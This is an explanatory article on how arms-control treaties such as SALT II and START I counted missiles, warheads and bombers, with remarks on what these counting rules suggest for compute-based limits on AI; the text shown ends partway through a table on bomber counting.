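# Counting rules in arms control and what they offer limits on AI

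## What a counting rule does

Arms-control treaties set numerical limits on weapons, and each party needs some way of checking that the other keeps to them. Missile silos are fairly easy to count. A silo is a large hole in the ground with a heavy lid, it takes a long time to build, and analysts can find new ones in satellite photographs. Warheads are harder to count because they sit on top of the missile inside the closed silo, and one missile may carry a single warhead or ten. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the US Congress, states that physical inspection is the only sure way to tell how many warheads a missile carries once it is in its launcher. Before anyone can check a limit of 1,000 warheads, the parties therefore have to agree how many warheads to count for each silo.

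Such an agreement is a *counting rule*, an instruction for turning observable items into a total, the *counted number*, that the parties compare with the treaty limit. The *underlying quantity* is what the parties worry about, in this case warheads that could reach their territory. The counted number can differ greatly from the underlying quantity, and negotiators usually know this when they sign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the counting rules in that 2010 US-Russian agreement help the parties calculate the warheads "that count under the treaty limits", which is a narrower category than all existing warheads.

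START I, the US-Soviet treaty of 1991, took the separation further than a newcomer would expect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes the treaty's "warhead" as a unit of account rather than a physical object. The treaty uses other terms for the explosive devices themselves.

Limits on artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty. Analysts can spot a large data centre in satellite images, but it may look much the same whether its computers are training a new AI model or answering customers' questions. The images also cannot show how capable the resulting model is. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have so far counted proxies for capability, mainly computer chips and the amount of computation used to train a model.

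### The things to count and the ways of seeing them

An *ICBM* (intercontinental ballistic missile) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The START I negotiators based that figure on the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union. An *SLBM* is a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The *launcher* is the silo, submarine tube or special truck that holds and fires the missile. A *heavy bomber* is, roughly, one that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling or that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

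A *reentry vehicle* is the casing that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Each holds one warhead, so an inspector can count warheads by counting reentry vehicles, without seeing the warheads themselves. A missile with several reentry vehicles that can each go to a different target is *MIRVed*, from "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle". A small manoeuvring platform, the bus, releases them one after another.

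States watch each other's weapons in two main ways. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which work from outside the other state's territory. *On-site inspection* puts people or sensors inside it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out, states would run their satellites with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence, whereas inspections happen only where a treaty allows them. Specialists also separate *monitoring*, the collection of data, from *verification*, the largely political judgment of whether the data show compliance.

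The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from the time of the US debate on that treaty, describes satellites as best suited to checking quantities, such as the number of new silos. Radars can count warheads as a missile's bus releases them during a flight test, which satellites cannot do. A rival can therefore learn the largest number of warheads that a type of missile has released, but not how many are on the missile in a particular silo. Most of the counting rules for missiles were a response to that gap.

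In AI, a *chip* is a specialised processor that does the arithmetic for AI, such as Nvidia's H100. A *cluster* is a large number of chips that a fast network joins into one machine. In a *training run*, a developer uses a cluster to build a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often for weeks or months. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. Arithmetic is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure the amount of work, not its speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. The total FLOP used in a training run is its *training compute*.

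### How negotiators fill in what they cannot see

The basic method is *attribution*, in which the parties assign a fixed number to every item of a kind without looking inside it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of START I, the parties recorded the number for each existing missile type in a shared database, the Memorandum of Understanding. A missile with ten attributed warheads counted as ten, however many it actually carried.

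A *deeming clause* does the same for facts other than numbers. It is a treaty sentence under which an item "shall be considered" to be or to contain something, whether or not it does. In the State Department's text of START I, for example, each launch canister (the tube that some missiles are carried in and launched from) "shall be considered to contain an ICBM" from the day it leaves the factory with a missile inside until someone launches that missile or removes it for destruction. Similarly, a silo still counted as full if a crew took its missile out and did not replace it. Under the canister rule, the owner cannot argue that a canister is empty, and the inspector has no reason to demand that anyone open it. They can only dispute whether the object is a canister, and they can settle that by looking at it.

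Negotiators sometimes agree on a *discount*, a rule that deliberately counts an item at less than it can carry or do. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

All of these devices give owners a reason to disguise what they have, for example by making a missile that counts as ten look like one that counts as one. Counting rules therefore need *distinguishability*, which means that items that count differently must look different to the other side's observers. START I required some of the differences to be functional, meaning differences in what the item could do, so paint alone was not enough. Observers had to be able to see the differences by national technical means or, failing that, during an inspection. The owner chose the distinguishing features, and the other party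 could contest them in a joint commission. The requirement would be hard to meet for AI, because a treaty that counted training chips and inference chips differently would need the two to look different, and many chips do both jobs.

### One hundred silos

Suppose a country has 100 silos with one missile in each. The missiles are all of one type, which can carry from 1 to 10 warheads. Forty of them carry one warhead, 30 carry three and 30 carry eight, which makes 40 + 90 + 240 = 370 warheads, but only the owner knows this. A rival who knows the missile type but not the loads can say only that the total is between 100 and 1,000.

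| Counting rule | Counted number | Possible error | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| By launcher: one per silo | 100 | Up to 900 too low (here 270) | The silos; satellites are enough |
| By maximum load: ten per silo | 1,000 | Up to 900 too high (here 630) | The silos, and the flight tests that establish the figure of ten |
| By inspected load: the owner declares each missile's load and inspectors check a sample | 370 | None if the declarations are true; up to 630 too low if they are false | The reentry vehicles on missiles that the inspectors pick |

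Counting launchers is easy and gives the exact number of silos, but only a minimum number of warheads. The owner could increase its warheads from 370 to 1,000 without building anything visible to satellites, and the count would stay at 100.

Counting by maximum load gives a ceiling, which a rival who fears being cheated will prefer. The ceiling holds only as long as ten really is the most the missile can carry. Lowenthal mentions that the parties had listed the Soviet SS-18 at ten warheads, although the Soviet Union had reportedly tested it in a way that would let it release fourteen. His figures for the Minuteman III give a real case like the invented silos. The United States had 550 of these missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. At the tested maximum of seven, they would have counted as 3,850.

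This rule counts every missile as full, so loading one lightly does not lower the owner's count. Lowenthal saw this as an incentive to fill each missile to the maximum. A treaty limit can therefore lead a country to deploy more warheads. Suppose the limit is 500. The invented country has only 370 warheads but is counted as having 1,000, so it must destroy 50 silos. It may then put ten warheads on each of the remaining 50 missiles. It would fully comply with the treaty while having 500 warheads, 130 more than before.

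Counting by inspected load avoids both distortions, at a price. The owner has to let foreign officers look at the top of a missile, perhaps with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design. And the inspectors cannot look at everything. Say they choose 10 of the 100 missiles at random. If the owner has secretly put ten warheads on 20 of the missiles that it declared as carrying one, the country has 180 undeclared warheads, and the chance that all ten picks miss them is

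(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095,

or a little under one in ten. If the owner has cheated on only five missiles, which is 45 extra warheads, the chance of missing them rises to about 58 percent. Ten inspections would probably expose a large fraud and would more often than not overlook a small one. They also describe only the day on which they take place. Lowenthal doubted that inspection could settle the matter unless it was comprehensive and repeated.

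### Accuracy, agreement and relevance

A count can be "right" in three senses. *Accuracy* is how close the number is to the true total of what it is meant to count. *Agreement* is whether two parties who apply the rule separately would reach the same number. *Relevance* is whether the number tracks what the parties are worried about.

START I counted warheads inaccurately. According to the Arms Control Association, in July 2009 the treaty's rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which actually deployed about 2,200. Yet the Congressional Research Service credits the same treaty with fifteen years in which the two governments monitored each other's forces and worked through questions of compliance. Accuracy can also depend on definitions. Bombers normally have no nuclear weapons aboard, because the weapons are kept in storage. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation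 observed, whether one warhead per bomber is too many or too few depends on the meaning of "operationally deployed".

The parties to START I agreed on how to count, and a lack of such agreement can do more damage than an inaccurate count. In the late 1980s NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two Cold War alliances in Europe, published different figures for their tanks. NATO counted 51,500 for the Pact and 16,424 for itself, while the Pact counted 59,470 for itself and 30,690 for NATO. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* calculated the effect on a proposal to bring both sides down to 95 percent of NATO's level. The Pact would have to withdraw 44 tanks for every one of NATO's on NATO's figures, and 20 on its own. Different counting rules explained part of the gap, so both alliances could have been counting honestly. A London research institute gave still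 other figures, 53,000 for the Pact and 22,200 for NATO, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reported that NATO attributed such differences to counting rules.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but contained no agreed definition of one, so each side declared the number it wished to count and neither could confirm the other's. Under a crude rule that counts every silo as ten warheads, two hostile governments that each count 100 silos will separately arrive at 1,000 warheads. A count can therefore be badly inaccurate and still be a good basis for checking compliance.

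A counting rule agreed for one treaty does not carry over to the next. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Threat Assessment Brief* sets out three successive warhead limits: 6,000 under START I, calculated from missile and bomber types; 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty, which did not define what counted; and 1,550 under New START, based mostly on the warheads actually loaded. Much of the 74 percent fall from 6,000 to 1,550 comes from the change in counting rules. The United States actually deployed roughly 2,200 warheads in 2009, and the cut from that number to 1,550 is about 30 percent, before adjusting for the discount on bombers.

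Relevance is the hardest of the three to secure, because what is easy to count is often not what matters most. A US negotiator on SALT II, the 1979 treaty, complained afterwards in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the two sides had been bargaining over launchers when "launchers don't kill". The Soviet Union was meanwhile putting more warheads on its missiles and making them more accurate, neither of which changed the launcher count. A declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites, says that launcher numbers are easier to monitor than warhead types, and that the weapon features the 1972 agreements barred each side from concealing made up "a declining share" of those that affected strategic stability. This widening gap between the counted number and the underlying quantity is *drift*, and it can happen without cheating.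 Even if a count of AI chips were exact and every inspector agreed on it, a developer with a better training method could get a more capable model out of the same chips.

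## Missiles counted by type: SALT II and START I

The first US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in the SALT I agreements of 1972, applied to launchers, partly because of what each side could monitor (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By the late 1970s, many missiles carried multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and SALT II was meant to account for this without inspections inside silos. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

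SALT II left verification to national technical means alone. Article XV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and radars and from deliberately hiding its own weapons. Neither side had to change how it already built or overhauled its weapons. The two governments also agreed on a database of their forces, which the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, was to keep up to date.

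The negotiators made no attempt to count warheads. They sorted launchers into those for MIRVed missiles and those for all other missiles, and set limits that fitted inside one another. The two largest figures, 2,400 and 1,320, dated from a meeting between Brezhnev and President Ford at Vladivostok in 1974, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Leaving aside ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, the limits were:

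| Items counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All ICBM and SLBM launchers, plus heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

Another article barred each side from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The most tested on any ICBM by then was ten. Each side could therefore work out that the other had at most 820 × 10 = 8,200 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs, without counting any of them.

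### One flight test decides for the whole type

These limits were usable only if an observer could tell which launchers were for MIRVed missiles. SALT II solved this problem with a *type rule*, which treats every item of a type as having any feature that one item of that type has been tested with. Article II(5) defines launchers of MIRVed missiles as launchers "of the types developed and tested for" such missiles. The agreed statements printed beneath it in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) set out the steps.

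Under SALT II, once a country has flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, all missiles of that type count as MIRVed, even if the country has also tested the type with a single warhead. Any launcher that contains or fires one of those missiles then counts as a launcher of MIRVed missiles, and so does every other launcher of the same type, except those used only for testing and training.

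One observed test could therefore determine how several hundred silos were counted. A silo for that type of missile counted as MIRVed even if it held a single-warhead version, so the owner gained nothing by claiming that it did. The two governments also listed the missiles that already counted as MIRVed, three American types and four Soviet ones, so they did not have to argue about old tests.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

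The type rule was hard to apply at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine. A US intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, lists 120 SS-11 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in October 1972. The SS-11 was an older missile without independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). By 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that US analysts associated with the SS-19, a newer MIRVed missile. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that year, says that some of these silos held SS-19s and others still held SS-11s, with "no hard evidence on the mix".

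Soviet negotiators had just offered to count every launcher for their three types of MIRVed ICBM, with these two fields as a special case. They said that more of the 180 silos held non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones. American satellites could not confirm this, and the treaty would not allow on-site inspections.

A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the matter with Carter in a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and maintained that launchers of MIRVed missiles had distinctive features that US satellites could see. He nevertheless agreed to count all the launchers in both areas under the limit of 820, a decision he described as painful. He linked the concession to Carter's statement that there would be no separate limit on how many heavy missiles, the largest Soviet ICBMs,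 could be MIRVed. The resulting sentence in the agreed statements of SALT II places all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas in the MIRVed totals.

The 180 silos used up 22 percent of the Soviet allowance of 820. If the Soviet negotiators had told the truth in 1976 and the mix had not changed, more than 90 of those silos counted as MIRVed although their missiles were not. The Soviet Union lost the right to deploy that many real MIRVed ICBMs elsewhere because it had built silos that looked alike. Gromyko may have been right that a careful analyst could tell the silos apart, but the settlement worked without the two governments having to agree on that.

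To keep the problem from recurring, they also required any launcher that either side built or substantially altered after SALT II took effect to have externally visible design features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. The same rule applied to submarines. Work already under way in 1979 was exempt.

SALT II still left two gaps. Carter described one to Gromyko in the same conversation. A country could test a new missile without multiple warheads and later fit it with a set it had already tested on another missile. Gromyko replied that he had thought national technical means could tell a MIRVed missile from a non-MIRVed one during a test. They can, but they show only what the missile carried during that test.

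SALT II's other gap was that it did not limit the number of missiles, including spares. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* objected that the treaty almost invited a sudden "break out" from its limits, because it counted launchers and a launcher can fire more than once. The article described a Soviet exercise in reloading up to forty silos of the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile. SALT II did ban systems for rapid reloading and the storage of surplus ICBMs at launch sites.

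### START I gives each missile a number

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited warheads. Article II in the State Department's *START Treaty* allows each side 6,000 attributed warheads, of which no more than 4,900 may be on ballistic missiles. Of those 4,900, no more than 1,540 may be on heavy ICBMs and no more than 1,100 on ICBMs on mobile launchers. Each side may also have no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

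For every missile type that existed in 1991, the treaty takes the number of warheads from the Memorandum of Understanding. The US government's legal commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, adds that the two sides had agreed on nearly all of these numbers at a summit in December 1987. Some of the entries for September 1990, which the Federation of American Scientists (1991) compiled, show how the arithmetic works:

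| Missile | Deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Counted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman III | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| US Peacekeeper (MX) | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| US Trident I | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Soviet SS-11 | 326 | 1 | 326 |
| Soviet SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| Soviet SS-19 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| Soviet SS-N-18 | 224 | 3 | 672 |

Several of these numbers were negotiated. The Minuteman III and the SS-18 both count as carrying fewer warheads than the maximum Lowenthal gave for them. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles but counted as one warhead each, because the three could not go to separate targets.

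The attributed number was also a limit on each missile, and neither side could produce, test or deploy a missile with more warheads than that. An SS-18 with eleven warheads would have violated START I even if the Soviet total had been thousands below 6,000. This made the inspectors' work much simpler, because one overloaded missile proved a violation whatever the rest of the force carried.

### New missiles and the 40-percent rule

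A missile developed after 1991 would have no number in the Memorandum of Understanding, so START I attributes to it the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner has flight-tested the type. A missile's bus can perform the manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, and the treaty counts each such manoeuvre as one more reentry vehicle tested. If the bus releases four reentry vehicles and performs the manoeuvre six more times without releasing anything, the missile has been tested with ten.

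Missiles also release decoys and other *penetration aids*, which help warheads get past defences. The manoeuvres for releasing these aids did not count as long as they differed from those for releasing reentry vehicles. An owner who wanted uncounted decoys therefore had to release them in a recognisably different way.

All of this depends on the other side being able to follow the test. During a flight test, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, called *telemetry*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the definitions, START I banned encrypting or jamming these signals, as well as recording the data on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting it. A few tests a year were exempt from the bans on encryption and on-board recording.

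Carter's objection from 1977 would still apply if a new missile's number came from tests alone. A country could test a large missile with two warheads, have it counted as two, and later load it with eight. The negotiators closed this gap with a minimum based on the missile's *throw-weight*, which is the weight it can deliver after its boosters have burned out, including the reentry vehicles, the bus and any decoys. Under the *40-percent rule* the attributed number can be no lower than

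0.40 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type,

rounded down to a whole number. Take a new missile with a throw-weight of 4,100 kg whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 200 kg. Forty percent of 4,100 is 1,640, and 1,640 ÷ 200 = 8.2, so the missile counts as at least eight warheads. If its owner has tested it with three, it still counts as eight. If the owner has tested it with ten, it counts as ten.

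The 40 percent figure was also a compromise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, modern missiles use about half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the bus. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its less efficient designs used less than half, and it did not want them counted as carrying more than they could. If half of its throw-weight went to reentry vehicles, the missile in the example could carry 2,050 kg of them, or ten. A country with an efficient design could therefore test it with eight, have it counted as eight, and still have room for two more.

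The owner also had some control over the divisor. If it tested a single reentry vehicle of 150 kg on the same missile, the result would be 10.9 and the minimum would rise to ten for every missile of that type. A country could build a missile with spare capacity under this rule, but to keep the count low it had to test only heavy reentry vehicles, so it could not be sure that the missile worked with a larger number of light ones.

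The two sides could dispute throw-weight itself. Late in the talks, the Soviet negotiators insisted on a method of calculating the throw-weight of one submarine missile, the SS-N-23, that the Americans thought was wrong for its design. The United States accepted the Soviet figure but formally stated its own view and reserved the right to challenge the method if it was used for a new missile. This let both sides use the same number without agreeing on how the missile worked.

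### When an item begins to count

A counting rule must also specify when a launcher starts to count. A silo takes months to build, and its owner could otherwise call it unfinished for as long as that was convenient. Under START I, a silo becomes subject to the limits once the excavation is finished and the concrete poured, or twelve months after digging begins, whichever comes first. From then on it "shall be considered to contain" a deployed ICBM. Each launch tube on a new submarine counts as containing a missile from the day the submarine is first launched. Satellites can observe these events, or at least date them approximately.

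These clauses could produce strange results. A navy might launch a submarine before its intended missile had been flight-tested. Its tubes had to count as containing missiles, but an untested missile had no warheads attributed to it. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the owner would have to declare that the tubes held an existing type of missile and give notice of a conversion later. START I also counted each launch tube on a special-purpose submarine as holding one missile, although those tubes were not allowed to contain any.

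Missiles outside their launchers also needed rules, particularly after the complaints about reloading. A missile stored in pieces could be counted several times or not at all. START I therefore counted the first stage, the lowest section, as the whole missile and did not count the rest separately. This rule covered all American missiles. Nearly all Soviet ICBMs travelled fully assembled in launch canisters, so the treaty counted each canister with its missile as one missile. START I also addressed part of the reloading problem by allowing no more than 250 spare missiles of types associated with mobile launchers.

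The deeming clause for canisters was partly a concession to Soviet negotiators, who insisted throughout the talks that a canister was an inseparable part of its missile. The clause exempted canisters that held training models, which crews could keep anywhere, including at undeclared sites. Satellite images cannot show whether a canister holds a training model or a live missile. If the United States photographed a canister at an undeclared site, it could raise the matter with the Soviet side, which would be expected to offer some proof of its contents, perhaps by letting inspectors visit.

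Because an emptied silo still counted as full, a missile removed for maintenance could have counted twice. START I avoided this by treating the missile as still in the silo, as long as it stayed on the same base and no other missile had replaced it.

### Downloading

When missiles are counted by type, a country gets no credit for removing warheads from them. START I made a limited exception, known as *downloading*, that let a country remove warheads from an existing type of missile and have the lower number attributed to that type. Each side could reduce its count by up to 1,250 warheads this way.

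A downloaded missile can still carry its old load. Its owner could put the warheads back from storage, and the missile would look the same from outside. Most of the conditions in Article III address this risk. Apart from one named missile on each side, a country could download only two types, by at most four warheads per missile and 500 in total. It also could not keep ICBMs of the same type but with different attributed numbers at the same base, so inspectors could tell from the base which number applied even though the missiles looked alike. Submarine missiles were separated by ocean instead.

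If a country cut more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform at the front that held the reentry vehicles and replace it with a new one. For the Minuteman III, one of the two named missiles, it had to do this after any cut. The purpose was to stop a country from restoring the old load simply by taking warheads out of storage, since a platform built for eight reentry vehicles still has places for eight when it carries only four.

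This requirement was rather weak. The negotiators never defined a reentry vehicle platform, so each side decided what it had to destroy, and the Federation of American Scientists found no provision for verifying the destruction. Another condition may have deterred cheating more effectively. A country that downloaded an ICBM to six warheads could not put more than six on any new type of ICBM it deployed afterwards, although the two named missiles were exempt.

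The other named missile was the Soviet SS-N-18, which the two governments had listed at seven warheads in 1987. In late 1990 Soviet officials said that they had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the old platforms. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter and added that the new front ends could not physically hold more than three. The United States accepted the lower number but counted the reduction against the Soviet allowance. Removing four warheads from each of the 224 deployed missiles used 896 of the 1,250 allowed, leaving 354 for other reductions.

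The United States needed its own allowance to comply with the limit of 6,000 warheads. The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists 500 Minuteman IIIs with 1,200 attributed warheads, 300 fewer than at three each. It also lists 144 Trident I missiles with six warheads each instead of eight, which lowers the count by another 288. The American total was 5,966. Without these two reductions, it would have been 6,554.

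### Inspections and the joint commission

START I added on-site inspection to the satellites and radars used to verify SALT II. Before the treaty took effect, each side had to exhibit its missiles, launchers and bombers so that the other could check the technical details in the database. Inspectors then made baseline visits to confirm the numbers. At factories that made ICBMs for mobile launchers, the other side could set up permanent monitoring posts and inspect containers and vehicles leaving the site.

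To check warhead numbers, Article XI gave each side the right to inspect the front ends of deployed missiles and confirm that they held no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to them. Inspectors named the base only after arriving in the country, which left the host little time to rearrange anything. Escorts from the host country met them at the point of entry and stayed with them throughout. According to the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, inspectors could examine everything within the boundary marked on the agreed site diagram, with a few exceptions.

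START I inspectors checked only whether a missile carried more reentry vehicles than the number of warheads attributed to its type. An SS-18, attributed ten, passed whether it carried ten or four. The host never had to declare how many warheads were on a particular missile. New START later replaced attribution with a declared load for each missile, so inspectors could find either more or fewer warheads than declared.

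A sample of inspections could miss a few overloaded missiles, but a country that wanted to overload a type on a large scale would usually have had to test it with the extra warheads first, and the other side could watch for such tests with radar and telemetry. The exception was a downloaded missile, which its owner had already tested with the higher number of warheads. Verification then depended mostly on inspections, which is a good reason for the treaty to have kept downloading within narrow limits.

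Disputes went to the *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* (JCIC), the successor to the commission under SALT II. It could not force a settlement, so a great deal depended on what applied while the two sides disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists describes three different answers in the treaty:

- If a country built a missile with a fundamentally new kind of front section, the JCIC had to decide whether the 40-percent rule applied. Until it did, the missile counted at its highest tested number. This favoured the owner, and the treaty therefore allowed each side only two such types.
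- A country could not convert a mobile launcher to a different missile until the JCIC had agreed on the procedure. The other side therefore had a veto in practice.
- If a country deployed an entirely new kind of weapon and denied that the treaty covered it, it had to try to resolve the objection, but it could go on deploying the weapon in the meantime.

A country that expects to benefit from delay has little reason to settle. The rule on mobile launchers put pressure on the country that wanted to make the change to settle, but the rule on new kinds of weapons put almost no pressure on it.

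### The declared totals and the warheads in Ukraine

START I took effect in December 1994. The Soviet Union had broken up by then, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over its obligations. The treaty lowered the ceiling in stages, to 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The parties exchanged updated figures every six months. The numbers for 1990 and 2000 come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* and those for 2005 from the State Department.

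| Date | United States | Soviet Union or its successors |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| January 2000 | 7,763 | 6,998 (Russia 6,472, Ukraine 526) |
| January 2005 | 5,966 | 4,732 (all in Russia) |

The American count fell by 44 percent between 1990 and 2005, and the Soviet and Russian count by 54 percent. START I counted bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could, so these totals leave out some weapons. They also include many warheads that were not on any missile. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States took more warheads off its missiles than the downloading rules credited. Each Trident II missile still counted as eight warheads, though most, if not all, carried fewer.

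Ukraine was an extreme case. START I counted 526 warheads there in January 2000, although Ukraine had already sent all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia. It still had SS-24 missiles with 270 attributed warheads and bombers with another 256, and the treaty counted those warheads until their delivery systems were eliminated. Ukraine could not remove the missiles from the count by declaring them scrapped. *START I*, a legal analysis of the treaty, explains that an item left the count only after its owner had eliminated it by the prescribed procedures.

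The transfer did not raise Russia's total either. A warhead in a Russian depot belonged to no deployed missile or bomber, so START I did not count it. This follows from treating a warhead as a unit of account. There was a practical case for doing so, because inspectors could watch a crew destroy a silo, but START I gave them no way to follow a warhead to a depot or make sure it stayed there. Ukraine's count had fallen to zero by January 2005.

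## Bombers counted at less than they carry

START I often credited a missile with more warheads than it carried, but it did the reverse with bombers. A B-52, the main American heavy bomber, can carry about 20 nuclear weapons, and START I counted most B-52s as either ten or one.

A bomber's load is harder to determine than a missile's because a ground crew can change it for each mission, while a missile can sit in its silo with the same warheads for years. A bomber can carry gravity bombs, short-range attack missiles (SRAMs) or air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), which are small pilotless jets. It must get through the other side's air defences to use bombs or SRAMs, but it can release long-range ALCMs from outside those defences and turn back.

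SALT II barely dealt with this, since it counted a bomber as one launcher whatever it carried. The treaty did cap ALCMs with a range above 600 km, at an average of 28 for each bomber equipped to carry them. A country with the full 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles had room for 120 such bombers, and so for 120 × 28 = 3,360 ALCMs. In practice the limit on the number of bombers mattered more than the average. President Reagan decided in May 1986 to stop observing the unratified treaty, and the United States exceeded the limit later that year by fitting one more B-52, the 131st, with cruise missiles. His national security adviser, Poindexter, asked him to approve the details of its deployment in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*.

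### The offer at Reykjavik

In the START talks, Soviet negotiators at first wanted every weapon on a bomber to count the same as a warhead on a ballistic missile. Edward Rowny, a general who negotiated for the United States, recalls replying that this was unacceptable because American bombers needed their weapons to get through strong Soviet air defences. The original American position was to limit only the number of bombers and leave their weapons uncounted, according to *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (1989), an internal White House paper.

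In September 1986 Rowny tried out a compromise on two Soviet officials at a conference in Dagomys, a Black Sea resort. By his account, a bomber would count as one missile system and all the ALCMs on it as one warhead. A month later Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik and set their arms control experts to work overnight, starting at 8 p.m. on 11 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviet experts, and Paul Nitze led the Americans.

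As Rowny tells it, the Americans said they could accept a limit of 6,000 warheads only if it did not include individual bomber weapons. Akhromeyev then offered, to Rowny's "pleasant surprise", to count a bomber carrying only bombs as a single weapon, which the Americans found entirely satisfactory.

The Soviet minutes, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), contain the same offer but describe a more difficult conversation. For most of the night Nitze refused to count bombs and SRAMs, while Akhromeyev maintained that every bomber had to count for something, even if different bombers counted differently. After several adjournments Nitze asked whether the 6,000 included bombs and SRAMs. Akhromeyev answered that each bomber armed with them would count as one launcher and one warhead, like an old Minuteman missile with a single warhead. A bomber that also carried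 one long-range cruise missile would count as two warheads. Nitze first objected that this changed the issue, then accepted it and asked for clear wording in the text.

Akhromeyev justified the low number by the limited range of bombs and SRAMs. Earlier that night, he had refused to make the same allowance for cruise missiles. He argued that their 2,500 km range let a bomber strike inside the other side's defences, which made the bomber no less capable than a ballistic missile. The American argument about air defences applied much better to bombs than to long-range ALCMs, and the two sides went on to treat these weapons separately.

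In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, writes that the Reykjavik results were never officially agreed but that the negotiators later used them as the framework for the treaty. He considers the one-warhead rule for bombers the biggest Soviet concession to the United States, which had the stronger bomber force and so gained a substantial number of warheads on top of its 6,000.

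### Ten for an American bomber, eight for a Soviet one

The negotiators took several more years to agree on cruise missiles. By 1989 the United States was proposing to count ten warheads for each bomber equipped with air-launched cruise missiles, regardless of how many it could carry. It had earlier proposed six. The Soviet Union wanted to count the maximum number each bomber could carry.

According to Davis's paper, the Americans resisted because crews could quickly change a bomber's capacity for ALCMs, which made verifying specific loads "virtually impossible". Counting by capacity would also have forced the United States either to modify its bombers to hold fewer missiles or to accept unrealistically high numbers. The paper admits that a flat count of ten per bomber was verifiable only because it "defines away the problem" of counting capacity. Soviet negotiators objected that a future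 wide-bodied aircraft could carry dozens of ALCMs and still count as ten.

The United States had reasons beyond verification for wanting a discount. The military wanted enough bomber weapons to cover its list of targets after the cuts in missiles. Some officials also hoped that a generous count would encourage the Soviet Union to shift from ballistic missiles to bombers, while others feared that it would favour the Soviet Union in the long run because Soviet air defences were stronger. The paper acknowledges that both sides could exploit the rule equally. It adds that, under any of the proposals being considered, the only meaningful limit on what the Soviet Union could load if it broke out of the treaty would be the capacity of its whole heavy bomber force.

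The final rules, in the State Department's text of START I, drew on both proposals:

| Bombers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, up to a threshold | 10 warheads each for the first 150 | 8 warheads each for the first 180 |
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, above the threshold | The number of ALCMs they are actually equipped for | The same |
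| All other nuclear-armed heavy bombers | 1 warhead each | 1 warhead each |

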